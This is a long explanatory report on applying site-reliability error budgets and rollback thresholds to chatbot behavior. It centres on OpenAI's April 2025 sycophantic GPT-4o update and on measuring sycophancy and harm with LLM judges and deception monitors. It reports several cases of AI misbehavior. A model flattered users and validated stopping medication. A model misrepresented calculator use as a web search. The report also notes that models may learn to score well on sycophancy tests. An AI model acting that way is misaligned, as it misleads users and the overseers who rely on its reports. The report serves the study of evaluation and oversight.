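# Error budgets and pre-committed rollback thresholds for AI model behavior

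## What is an error budget, and how could one apply to a model's behavior?

An error budget is the amount of failure that the operators of an online service agree to accept over a fixed period, such as one failed request in every thousand over four weeks. Developers keep releasing changes until failures use up the budget, then stop releasing and work on repairs. The idea comes from site reliability engineering (SRE), which applies the methods of software engineering to running large online services. According to the *Introduction* to Google's SRE handbook, the discipline grew out of a team of seven engineers that the company assigned to a newly hired software engineer in 2003.

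Companies change their AI chatbots often, and a change can make the answers worse while every server runs normally. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that led GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, to praise users' ideas regardless of merit. *The SLA Illusion* (2026), an article on the software engineering blog tianpan.co, reports that the company's API availability never dropped. A change for the worse while the service stays up is called a behavioral regression. This particular fault, flattering or agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests, is called sycophancy. Some engineers now propose to handle such faults as a reliability team handles failed requests. They would set a limit before the release, measure the model against it, and roll back the release if the model exceeds the limit.

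### From a measurement to a rule

The method starts with a service-level indicator (SLI), a measure of how well a service is doing. *Implementing SLOs*, a chapter of Google's workbook, recommends writing it as a fraction, good events divided by all events. The usual example is successful requests divided by all requests. The chapter distinguishes what an indicator should capture from how engineers collect it. For example, a team may want to know the share of home-page requests that load within 100 milliseconds, and could measure it from the server's log or from a script in the user's browser. The two results will differ because the log misses requests that never reach the server.

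A service-level objective (SLO) is the target for an indicator over a stated period, such as 99.9% of requests over four weeks. Google's engineers insist that 100% is the wrong target for almost everything, though *Introduction* makes an exception for pacemakers and anti-lock brakes. Users' phones and home connections fail far more often than the service does, so users cannot notice the last fraction of a percent of reliability. Google's *Embracing Risk* says that each further increment of reliability can cost as much as 100 times the one before. A team that promised 100% could also never update anything.

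The error budget is then 1 minus the objective. Thurgood (2018), in *Example Error Budget Policy*, a template that Google published, works it out for an online game that receives 1,000,000 requests in four weeks:

(1 − 0.999) × 1,000,000 = 1,000 permitted errors.

An error budget is enforced through an error budget policy, a written agreement on what happens, and who decides, when the budget runs out. Under Thurgood's policy, a team that has overspent in the preceding four weeks halts all changes and releases, except security fixes and fixes for highest-priority problems, until the service is back within its objective. The team must also write an analysis of any single incident that uses more than 20% of the budget, here 200 errors. Developers must work on reliability if their own bug caused the overspend, but may continue building features if the cause was a company-wide network fault. Thurgood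 adds that the policy is not a punishment and that "halting change is undesirable".

Some companies set milder consequences. *Engineering Error Budgets*, the published rules of GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, sets an objective of 99.95%, which leaves about 20 minutes of failure in 28 days. A team that exceeds its budget must put reliability ahead of new features, and exceeding it three months in a row may bring further restrictions, but the standard rule contains no automatic freeze. An error budget can therefore mean quite different things at different companies, depending on the policy attached to it. According to Google's workbook, an objective is just another reporting metric if the organization has not committed to any consequence.

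### Why developers accept a limit

Google attributes roughly 70% of its outages to changes to a live system. Roth (2015) wrote more loosely in *(Un)Reliability Budgets*, an early article on error budgets, that most outages of Google's services follow the deployment of a change. This puts developers and operators in conflict. Companies judge developers by how much they release and operators by how little breaks, so operators have a reason to resist releases.

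*Introduction* describes the result as trench warfare. Operators added launch reviews with a check for every problem that had ever caused an outage. Developers responded with fewer "launches" and more "flag flips" and "incremental updates", which the reviews did not cover. Most teams reached an informal balance, but *Embracing Risk* observes that nobody could show it reflected anything better than the engineers' negotiating skill.

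An error budget lets teams settle their disagreement before a particular launch is at stake. Product managers propose the objective, developers and operators agree to it, and a neutral monitoring system counts the errors. When the budget is nearly used up, developers will ask for more testing themselves, because another bad release would stall their next launch. Google's engineers say this works only if someone has the authority to stop a launch. They also allow the parties to loosen the objective if it slows development too much.

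It is harder to say how well this works outside Google, because most of the testimony comes from the company that invented the method. *SLO Adoption and Usage in Site Reliability Engineering* (McCoy and Forsgren, 2020), a survey that Google produced with the publisher O'Reilly, found that 46% of the companies in its sample used service-level objectives, and 40% of those had done so for a year or less.

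### Burn rate

Reliability teams set alarms on the burn rate, which is how fast a service is using up its error budget, so that they notice problems before the period ends. The burn rate is the observed error rate divided by the permitted one. If a bad release pushes the error rate of Thurgood's game to 0.5% and the objective permits 0.1%, the burn rate is 5, and a full 28-day budget will last 28 ÷ 5 = 5.6 days. At a burn rate of 1, the budget lasts exactly the full period. Google's *Alerting on SLOs* gives the equivalent figures for a 30-day period with the same objective: an error rate of 1% exhausts the budget in three days, and a total outage exhausts it in 43 minutes.

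### What counts as a release for a chatbot

For an ordinary web service, a release is new code, but a chatbot has more parts that can change its behavior. The company can train the model further, which produces new weights, the learned numbers that determine its output. It can edit the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before the user's message. It can change the surrounding code, such as the code that decides how much of an earlier conversation the model sees. It can also adjust the safety filters that screen inputs and outputs. The company can change or reverse each of these separately, for example by restoring last week's system prompt while keeping this week's weights.

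The definition of a release should cover more than new weights. Honeycomb, a company that sells monitoring software and built a feature on a language model, warned that subtle changes to a prompt can produce dramatically different behavior. Reliability engineers had already reached a similar view about ordinary software. Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* asks for staged rollouts of configuration changes as well as of new code, and Thurgood's policy counts data changes as releases. The history of the flag flips also supports a broad definition, since people in a hurry will edit the prompt if only new weights count as a release.

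The system that runs a model matters too. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) measured openly available models on different hosting companies' servers and found that slow responses depended on the host as well as the model. It proposes analyzing the two as a pair. The finding concerns speed, and whether a host's choices also affect a model's tone or honesty is a separate question. Still, the finding is a reason to set the budget for the whole service that users interact with. However, if a company changes the weights and the prompt on the same day and the indicator falls, no one can tell from the indicator alone which change to undo.

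### What the method would need

As with servers, an error budget for a model's behavior needs a number that tracks the behavior, a threshold set in advance, and someone who must act when the number crosses it.

The number is the hardest part to obtain. A failed web request is normally easy to detect because the server returns a status code in the 500s, although the hosting study found language model providers that returned success codes with error messages inside. A flattering reply, however, returns the same code as an honest one. Google's engineers faced a version of this problem. *Embracing Risk* lists harm and loss of trust among the effects of a service failure, but says some of these effects are very hard to measure and counts unplanned downtime instead. A behavioral budget would have to count the effects that downtime doesn't capture.

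The workbook has a closer precedent. For systems that process data, it suggests feeding in inputs with known correct outputs and measuring the share the system gets right, and it cautions that the inputs must resemble real ones. A fixed set of test prompts for a chatbot works in much the same way, though an open-ended question seldom has a single right answer to compare with.

Another difficulty is that users can be happy with a model that behaves badly. Google considers an objective right if users are content when the service meets it and complain or leave when it doesn't, which is why the company can safely let product managers negotiate the target. That test fails for sycophancy, since many people enjoy being flattered. tianpan.co traces the GPT-4o episode to overtraining on users' thumbs-up ratings, and an indicator based on the same ratings would have shown the fault as an improvement.

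The company needs to set the threshold before it sees the new model's results. Otherwise, the people who want the launch will argue for a number that the model passes, which brings back the negotiation the threshold was meant to prevent. One way to pick a value is to start from current performance. In the workbook's example, a service succeeded on 97.123% of requests over four weeks, and the team rounded this down to an objective of 97%. A chatbot company could measure its current model and require the next one to do no worse. This catches regressions, but it accepts the current model's level of flattery.

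A behavioral policy would also need a remedy other than a freeze, which stops further changes but leaves the faulty version in place, where it continues to use up the budget. The appropriate remedy is a rollback, which returns users to an earlier version of the model, the prompt or the code. When a rollout goes wrong, Google's advice is to "roll back first and diagnose afterward". A rollback threshold is the measured value, fixed before release, at which a rollback is due.

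Someone has to enforce an error budget, and *Introduction* acknowledges that developers might not accept a halt to releases for the rest of a quarter unless their management mandates it. A behavioral budget would need that mandate at least as much, because a flattering model, unlike a crashed server, may be doing well commercially when someone has to withdraw it.

### What engineers have built so far

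Service-level objectives for the speed and availability of language models are already common. Models produce text in tokens, which are fragments of words, and *PolyServe* (2025) describes the two usual measures of speed as the time to the first token and the time for each token after it. It sets the deadline for token number *i* at the first-token time plus *i* times the per-token time. With half a second allowed for the first token and 0.05 seconds for each one after, the hundredth token is due within 5.5 seconds. In their talk *Dashboards & Dragons* (2025), Bloomberg engineers Griffith and Furino set an objective that 99.9% of requests receive their first token within 500 milliseconds over a rolling day, which allows 0.1% of the day's requests to be slower. They name the correctness of the output as a key issue for language models, but the objectives they work through concern speed and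 failed requests.

Proposals to apply error budgets to model behavior are recent and come mostly from practitioners and software vendors. Honeycomb recommended service-level objectives for its own language-model feature, arguing that nobody can write an ordinary regression test for it. tianpan.co (2026) gives the example of requiring 95% of sampled responses to score at least 4.0 on a quality rubric over a rolling 28 days. A company that graded 100,000 responses in that time could let up to 5,000 score below 4.0.

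That budget is 50 times as loose as the one for Thurgood's game, so a bad release would use it up more slowly. If 4% of replies normally score too low and a bad release doubles the share to 8%, the burn rate rises from 0.8 to 1.6, and a full budget would still last 17.5 days. For behavior, then, waiting for the budget to run out may be too slow a way to trigger a rollback, and a company would want a second threshold that compares the new version directly with the old one.

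Other proposals concern agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions such as approving a payment. *AgentSLA* (2025) sketches service agreements for agents, with quality measures that include the share of bias tests passed. In April 2026 Microsoft (2026) released an open-source toolkit with objectives and error budgets for agents. The package's description on PyPI, the public index of Python software (*Agent SRE*), explains the need for it with the example of a monitoring screen that shows all green when an agent has just approved a fraudulent transaction. According to Hughes's developer review, *agent-sre on PyPI*, the toolkit cuts off an agent whose safety indicator drops below 99%.

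*The CASE Framework* (August 2026), a proposal for companies that run many agents, keeps the usual error budget calculation but changes what happens as the budget runs out. The budget is (1 − SLO) × the number of decisions the agents take, and invented actions, policy breaches and actions outside an agent's remit count against it. As the remaining budget shrinks, the agents lose autonomy and humans review more of their decisions. When it reaches zero, the company stops giving the agents new scope. These events suit a budget fairly well because logs can often show whether an agent exceeded its permissions. Excessive flattery is harder to count because careful readers may disagree about whether a reply was too flattering.

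## Why did the flattering GPT-4o update get through in April 2025?

In April 2025, some of OpenAI's testers thought a new version of GPT-4o behaved oddly, but the company released it because the measurements looked good. OpenAI explained the decision on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). A later New York Times article, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees and adds details that the company left out.

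### The timeline

OpenAI rolled out the update on 24 and 25 April, and complaints began right away. One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Another wrote on Reddit that ChatGPT had supported their decision to stop taking a medicine, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos* (2026). OpenAI later acknowledged that the new version also validated users' doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

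OpenAI staff watched usage and feedback for two days and concluded by Sunday the 27th that they had to withdraw the update. Late that night they changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced the flattery. On Monday the 28th they began a full rollback to an earlier version of GPT-4o, which took around 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable during the switch. On Tuesday, according to MacRumors' *ChatGPT's Excessive Flattery Prompts OpenAI to Roll Back Update*, free users had the old version back, but paying users were still waiting. Users would therefore have had the flattering model for roughly three to five days, at a time when 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

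The version OpenAI restored was more balanced than the April update, as the company said, but it was still somewhat flattering. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that employees called the April update "HH" and the restored version "GG". GG dated from late March, and Altman, the chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, which included GG. The company kept GG because it was better at math, science and coding than earlier versions.

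### The suspected cause

OpenAI updates ChatGPT's model by training it further. Engineers first train it on examples of ideal answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The weight engineers give each signal affects how the model behaves.

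The April update combined several changes involving user feedback, the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each change had looked like an improvement when engineers tested it separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

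Invented numbers show how individually harmless changes can add up in this way. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.20 higher than a flattering one, the thumbs signal favors the flattering answer by 0.12, and another change favors it by 0.10. With either change alone, the honest answer still scores higher, by 0.08 or 0.10. With both, the flattering answer scores 0.02 higher, and training starts to push the model toward flattery. Testing the changes one at a time would not have revealed the problem, so a release gate, a test that a candidate must pass before it reaches users, has to be run on the combined model.

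The company presented this explanation as provisional and never published the weights. It also said that memory can make sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. Employees told the Times, more simply, that the training had relied too heavily on the exchanges users liked. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the short statement OpenAI issued during the rollback, also blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

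### What each check showed

Four kinds of check stood between the update and the public.

Offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, covered math, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. The results generally looked good, including those on behavior.

Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly tested whether a malicious user could get the model to do direct harm. They also covered high-stakes questions about suicide and health. A request for an opinion on a business plan is not malicious, so a flattering reply would have passed. OpenAI also measured hallucination (invented facts) and deception, but mainly to track progress and seldom to block a release. In the terms of Google's workbook, these measurements were closer to reporting metrics than to objectives.

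In the A/B test, the company gave the new version, called HH, to a small share of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with everyone else's. Engineers had made many candidate versions and tested a handful on users, and HH stood out. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. User approval therefore influenced the update twice, since thumbs data had helped train the model and ratings from the same product then helped select it. As a result, the A/B test could not independently check for a fault that came from optimizing for approval.

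The remaining check was a hands-on trial by experienced staff, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check". OpenAI says the testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Some were more concerned about the change in tone and style, and some said the model "felt" slightly off. The Times, however, reports that members of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate the user, and set up a channel on the company's messaging system to discuss sycophancy.

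Both accounts could be accurate if "explicitly flagged" refers to a formal item in the review. The difference still matters, because a vague unease among testers would have given the company little to follow up, whereas if they had already named the fault, someone could have written a few dozen test prompts and compared HH with GG before the launch. Neither account settles the question, since the Times relied on employees, most of them anonymous, and OpenAI was explaining its own mistake.

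None of OpenAI's release checks measured sycophancy directly. The company had research projects on related problems such as mirroring and emotional reliance, but had not made them part of the release process. It had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", and its Model Spec, its public guidelines for model behavior, already discouraged it. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022, so testing for it was feasible.

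### The decision

OpenAI says it had to decide whether to withhold an update with good test results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers", and that it launched because the users who had tried the update liked it. It later called this the wrong decision. According to the Times, the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT each day or week also influenced the launch. By April this rate had become an important measure for the product team, and the update did well on it.

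The testers lost the argument because they had an impression, while the people who wanted to release the update had numbers from real users. Nobody had agreed beforehand how much an impression should count, so the people who wanted to wait had to prove their case.

### What OpenAI promised, and what it has published since

In its 2 May account, OpenAI committed to treating problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, based on proxy measurements or qualitative signals, "even when metrics like A/B testing look ...". It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, try some updates on volunteers first, and publish the known limitations of small updates as well as large ones.

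OpenAI reported less sycophancy in the model that replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025. According to the model's safety report, the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the GPT-4o version then in use scored 0.145 on a fixed set of prompts that could elicit flattery, and the new default model scored 0.052, where lower is better. In early tests on real traffic, sycophantic replies fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward signal in training, so some of the improvement on the fixed prompts may come from the model learning what earns a good score. The drop in real traffic is better evidence, although OpenAI measured that too.

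Outside researchers have found improvement on related problems. A study by researchers at City University of New York and King's College London found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, which relays an October 2026 Wall Street Journal report. The nonprofit lab Transluce found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce delusional beliefs.

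OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (October 2025) included an evaluation set for emotional reliance, which had been a research topic outside the release process. OpenAI also gave more attention to deception. For its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), it took recent user conversations with identifying details removed, had the new model rewrite the last reply in each, and labeled the results automatically to estimate misbehavior in ordinary use before release. It estimated that some kinds of deception were more common than in the previous model and others less common, and it released GPT-5.5.

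Launches stopped by a behavioral score are harder to find. The nearest case in OpenAI's reports concerns a different kind of behavior. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company introduced blocking alignment evaluations after a security incident, and Astra had to go through them before staff could use it widely as a coding agent. OpenAI adopted those rules because of the model's hacking ability and the risk that it would act outside its permissions. They show that OpenAI can make behavior a condition of use when it considers the danger severe, but they are little evidence of what it would do about a flattering chatbot.

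OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026) covers an update to one of ChatGPT's everyday models. It reports a statistically significant fall in the share of acceptable replies to difficult prompts about gore, from 0.867 to 0.703, and about sexual content, from 0.857 to 0.806. OpenAI still launched the model, with an extra filter for graphic erotic content.

In August, OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol in long simulated conversations about self-harm, with a simulated user designed to provoke bad replies. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the share of replies that complied with its policy fell from 0.967 in the previous model to 0.901, so violations tripled from 3.3% to 9.9%. The company called the change statistically significant. It launched the model because it saw no increase in bad replies during tests with real users, and said it would keep monitoring and investigate the discrepancy.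 The May report contains a nearly identical sentence about monitoring.

As in April 2025, one kind of test showed a problem, results from live users were reassuring, and OpenAI launched the model. But the 2026 live test checked for harmful replies, while the 2025 one recorded whether people were pleased. The new model also scored better on self-harm than the May 2026 version, at 0.901 compared with 0.852. The decision may well have been reasonable, but the self-harm section doesn't give a score below which OpenAI would have held the model back, so an outsider can't tell whether 0.901 met a limit or OpenAI overrode one.

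The contents page of the August report lists no section on sycophancy. Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?* reports that on 29 October 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model for free users, to shorten its answers and cut what the release notes called "overly flattering language". Infobae, citing the AI news site Mixed, notes that the release notes had no comparative results on flattery. The safety report did disclose that factual errors rose on all six of the company's measures, though they stayed below the August model's level, and that the score on its mental health test fell from 51.73 to 48.68, with a standard error of about 0.97. OpenAI thus kept its promise to publish the limitations of small updates, but readers cannot check how much flattery this one removed.

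### Would a threshold have stopped it?

An error budget built on the indicators OpenAI already had would not have stopped the update, because none of them measured sycophancy. The servers kept working, and the safety tests checked for other faults.

A budget based on user approval would have done worse. If the objective were that no more than 5% of rated replies receive a thumbs-down, and HH received fewer than GG, as the A/B test suggests, the flattering model would have used the budget more slowly. Teams with budget to spare can usually release faster and take more risks, so flattery would have given the product team more freedom. Going back to GG would then have counted as a decline in quality. The problem would not have been limited to this A/B test. According to Tom's Guide, a 2026 Stanford study in *Science* found that its 2,400 participants preferred flattering answers and came away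 more convinced that they were right.

User feedback did help expose the fault once everyone had the update. Vocal users hated it, and OpenAI lists user feedback among the signals it was watching that weekend. People who enjoy one flattering answer may tire of the hundredth, and a short test with a small group can miss that. Public complaints differ from average ratings, however, and OpenAI did not publish the ratings from those days. An alarm based on user approval might have gone off after the launch, but judging by the A/B test, it would not have stopped the launch.

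A threshold on a direct measure of sycophancy would have had a much better chance of stopping the update. The fault was obvious to users within hours, so a comparison of HH with GG on a few hundred suitable prompts would probably have shown it. After a failed test, the product team would also have had to justify an exception, whereas without one the testers had to justify a delay.

However, GG was already too flattering, and a rule that each version may be only slightly worse than the last allows a slow decline. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. If the rule let each update be 10% more sycophantic than the one before, five updates could raise sycophancy by 61% (1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61) without any of them breaking it. OpenAI would also need a fixed limit or a comparison with an older version that it trusts.

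A rollback threshold could have shortened the time people had the update that weekend. OpenAI went from a partial to a complete rollout in about a day, then monitored the update for two days before acting. If it had rolled out more slowly and measured sycophancy in a sample of live replies, it might have stopped while most people still had the previous version, GG. A threshold would not have shortened the rollback itself, which took 24 hours.

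Faults that nobody thought to measure are a harder problem, because a numerical limit cannot catch them, and OpenAI concedes that its evaluations "won't catch everything". The testers' unease was the only warning that did not depend on someone having chosen what to measure. OpenAI's promise to block launches on qualitative signals is meant to address this gap, but it doesn't specify whose unease counts or how much is enough. A firmer rule would state in advance that if a set number of testers object, the release waits until someone has built a test for their objection and the model has passed it. In April 2025 that might have taken a few days. The total delay over a year would depend on how often testers object to updates that turn out to be fine, and OpenAI's account gives no figure for that.

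## Can sycophancy and harmful output be measured well enough to set a limit?

Servers count failed requests automatically, but not sycophantic or harmful replies. Someone must decide what qualifies, choose which replies to examine, grade them, check the grades against human judgments and report how uncertain the result is. A mistake at any of these steps can make a release look better or worse than it is.

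### Defining the bad event

The company first needs a rule that classifies every reply as good or bad. For harmful output, it can start from its content policy. The graders behind OpenAI's safety scores, for example, check whether a reply breaks the relevant policy. Sycophancy is harder to define, and researchers use different definitions.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), a study of conversations with its chatbot, graded Claude on whether it pushed back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) uses a narrower definition of sycophancy, under which a model passes if it keeps a correct answer when the user disputes it.

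The narrower test is easier to grade because its questions have known answers, but it would have missed the "soggy cereal cafe" reply of April 2025. That user disputed nothing, and a business idea has no correct answer. Anthropic's broader criteria would probably have caught it, but a grader would then have to decide how good the idea is, and careful people can disagree about that. A careless grader using these criteria might also call it flattery when a model changes its mind because the user supplied a new fact.

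Examples help to settle such cases. Anthropic describes a model agreeing that someone's partner is "definitely gaslighting" them after hearing only one side. Before the release, a company could write its definition, along with a few hundred sample replies and the agreed verdict on each. Otherwise, people who want the launch can argue about the definition instead of the number.

### Choosing the replies

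The company can grade the model's replies to a fixed set of test prompts or to real users. Test prompts are available before launch, but the error rate on them may poorly predict the error rate in ordinary conversations.

By the time of GPT-5, recent models scored almost perfectly on OpenAI's older test of forbidden content, so the test was no longer useful. OpenAI replaced it with Production Benchmarks, a harder set with longer conversations. In its October 2025 addendum, the company said it had built the benchmarks around cases its existing models handled badly, and that "error rates are not representative of average production traffic". On the mental health set, the August version of ChatGPT's default model gave acceptable replies 27.3% of the time, and the October version 92.6%. These figures don't measure how often ChatGPT mishandled actual conversations with people in distress.

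A hard test set therefore cannot be used to set the level of an error budget. It can help compare two versions of a model, but the comparison may favor the new one. If developers pick cases because the old model failed them, the old model gets an artificially low score, and almost any different model will do better. Anthropic's test of its newer models has a similar weakness, since it used real conversations in which earlier versions of Claude had been sycophantic. In that test, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 when giving relationship advice.

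A random sample of real conversations gives a more meaningful rate of sycophancy. Anthropic sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026, kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users, and found roughly 38,000 in which people wanted advice about their own lives. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these, including 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

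The overall rate depends on what people talk about as well as on the model. Relationship questions made up 12% of the advice conversations. If that share rose to 20% and Claude behaved as before, the overall rate would rise from 9% to about 10.5%. A company should therefore keep the mix of topics fixed when it compares months, or set a separate limit for each topic.

OpenAI has published less about the level of sycophancy in live use. Its GPT-5 report gives the 69% and 75% reductions but not the rates before and after, so a reader can't derive a budget from them. The score on the offline test, which uses fixed prompts, fell by 64%, so in this case the test roughly matched the size of the improvement in live use.

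Live measurements have a drawback for a release gate, because users must already have the new model. To avoid this, OpenAI simulates the release by replaying recent conversations with the new model, as it did for the GPT-5.5 deception estimates. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested the method on several releases by comparing its forecasts with the rates the same graders found after launch.

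When the live rate of a kind of misbehavior changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 comparable cases. Hard test prompts predicted it correctly in 7 of 13, barely better than chance. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the same work, reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5.

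Some forecasts were much worse. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.4 would use a browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a web search 1.7 times per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Overall, the simulation did about as well as assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, and was more accurate in only 11 of 20 categories. It was more accurate for 8 of the 11 large changes, which are what a release gate mainly exists to catch. OpenAI says the method cannot be expected to measure behavior rarer than about one in 200,000 messages.

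### Grading, and checking the grader

People can't read hundreds of thousands of replies for every release, so companies use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output. A good judge has a high true-positive rate, the share of bad replies it flags, and a low false-positive rate, the share of good replies it flags. To estimate these rates, people label a sample of replies and compare their labels with the judge's.

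Developers and researchers often publish modest checks of their automated graders. Kaplan compared the judge's labels with those of two reviewers on 60 replies, but one reviewer was an AI assistant, and the human read only 20 of the replies. Anthropic used a Claude model as its grader. The company says that the model may miscategorize conversations and that staff verified a small subset by hand.

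Human reviewers make mistakes too. When OpenAI tested the judge that looked for factual errors in GPT-5's replies, it agreed with human reviewers on 75% of claims. Staff examined the disagreements and found that the judge tended to catch real errors the reviewers had missed. People and a judge will probably agree no more often on whether a compliment was excessive.

A judge's accuracy on a test set may also not carry over to live traffic. OpenAI's GPT-5 report says that 81% of the flags raised by its deception monitor were correct on an internal data set, and that the monitor caught 84% of the deceptive cases. The 81% depends on how common deception was in that set. If half of the conversations were deceptive, these figures would imply that the monitor wrongly flagged about 20% of the honest ones. In ordinary use, it flagged only 2.1% of the replies from GPT-5's reasoning model, so it cannot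 be wrongly flagging honest replies at that rate. The company would have to measure false positives on ordinary conversations.

### False alarms and rare harms

Even a good judge gives misleading counts when the harm is rare. Suppose 0.1% of replies are harmful, and the judge catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of 100,000 replies, it flags 90 of the 100 harmful ones and 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. That is 1,089 flagged replies, or about 1.09%, and 92% of those flags are false.

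A company that knows the judge's error rates can correct for this. The flagged rate is made up of caught harms and false alarms:

flagged rate = true-positive rate × harm rate + false-positive rate × (1 − harm rate).

Solving for the harm rate gives

harm rate = (flagged rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (true-positive rate − false-positive rate).

In the example this is (1.089% − 1%) ÷ (90% − 1%) = 0.1%, which matches the true harm rate. But the calculation subtracts two nearly equal numbers, so a small error in the assumed false-positive rate changes the result a lot. The table shows what happens if the judge's false-positive rate changes slightly but the company still assumes it is 1%. The true harm rate is 0.1% in every row.

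| Actual false-positive rate | Flags per 100,000 replies | Estimated harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9% | 989 | about −0.01% |
| 1.0% | 1,089 | 0.10% |
| 1.1% | 1,189 | 0.21% |

An increase of a tenth of a percentage point doubles the estimate. If the company's objective allowed 0.2% of replies to be harmful, the company would go from having used half its budget to having overspent it, even though the model was no more harmful. A decrease of the same size would reduce the estimate to zero. Either could happen if the new model writes in a style that the judge scores differently, or if the judge's supplier updates it.

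One remedy is to have people read the flagged replies. In this example, they would read 1,089 of the 100,000 replies and confirm 90 as harmful, and the company would divide 90 by 0.9 to allow for the harmful replies the judge missed. False positives would then take up reviewers' time but not distort the estimate. Privacy rules may limit how many conversations staff can read, and the company would still need to know what share of harmful replies the judge misses.

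Defining the harm precisely also helps. In simulation, the graders in the OpenAI study flagged the calculator trick in only 1.7 of every 100,000 replies. Even if all of those flags were false, the false-positive rate on that question would be only about 0.002%. A 1% false-positive rate is therefore not inevitable, at least for faults as specific as this one.

This problem affects sycophancy less because sycophancy is common. If the same judge measured a fault that occurred in 9% of conversations, only about 10% of its flags would be false, and the drift from 1.0% to 1.1% would move the estimate from 9.0% to 9.1%. The larger uncertainty with sycophancy is whether the judge and the company's reviewers use the same definition.

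### Testing a model against a limit

A corrected estimate is still uncertain, because the company has graded only a sample and has only estimated the judge's error rates. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives a test that allows for both. The test starts from the assumption that the model fails too often and certifies the model only if the data are strong enough to reject that assumption, so the burden of proof is on the people who want to launch.

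The company first chooses the highest failure rate it will tolerate. People label a small set of replies, the judge labels the same set, and the company estimates the judge's error rates from the comparison. It then converts its tolerance into the rate at which this judge would flag a model that was exactly at the limit:

converted tolerance = false-positive rate + (true-positive rate − false-positive rate) × tolerance.

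The judge now grades a much larger set. To pass, the model's flagged rate must be below the converted tolerance by a safety margin, which grows as the data get scarcer. For a 5% risk of certifying a model that is actually over the limit, the margin is 1.645 × √(A + B + C), where

- A = converted tolerance × (1 − converted tolerance) ÷ number of judge-labeled replies
- B = tolerance² × true-positive rate × (1 − true-positive rate) ÷ number of bad replies in the human-labeled set
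- C = (1 − tolerance)² × false-positive rate × (1 − false-positive rate) ÷ number of good replies in the human-labeled set

Feng and colleagues ran simulations with a tolerance of 25%, 100 human labels and 10,000 judge labels. Suppose 25 of the 100 human-labeled replies are bad, and the judge catches 90% of bad replies and wrongly flags 10% of good ones. The converted tolerance is 10% + 80% × 25% = 30% and the margin is 5 percentage points, so the model passes if the judge flags fewer than 25% of its replies. This corresponds to a true failure rate below about 18.8%.

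About 98% of the uncertainty in this example comes from the 100 human labels, so grading another 10,000 replies with the judge would hardly help. A test based on the human labels alone would require a failure rate below 17.9%, and the 10,000 judge labels improve that limit by less than one percentage point.

A judge is worth using only if it is accurate enough. Feng and colleagues derive a condition for when their test beats human labels alone, and it is hard to meet when harms are rare. With a true harm rate of 0.1%, a tolerance of 0.2% and a judge that catches 90% of harms, the judge would have to wrongly flag fewer than about 0.05% of harmless replies. If it wrongly flagged 1%, the company would do better to test on the human labels alone. These figures are rough, since Feng and colleagues warn that their approximations lose precision when failures are rare.

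The experiments in *Noisy but Valid*, on toxic comments and on replies from a small chatbot, broadly matched the theory, though existing methods that use the judge's labels without modeling its errors often had a better chance of certifying a good model. The advantage of the paper's method is that it shows a company how good its judge needs to be. It handles only pass-or-fail labels and treats the human labels as the truth. Judging sycophancy is subjective, and Feng and colleagues say that subjective tasks, on which people disagree, remain an open problem.

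### Measuring a change instead of a level

A company can avoid some of these difficulties by testing whether the new version is worse than the old one. If the same judge grades both and makes the same mistakes on each, those mistakes largely cancel out. Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, calls such changes drift and built a test for them based on how laboratories check a scale.

He began with a null test in which each model answered every question twice, so any difference between the two sets of answers had to be noise. On one group of questions, the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero for 2 of the 40 model versions he tested, about as many as chance would produce.

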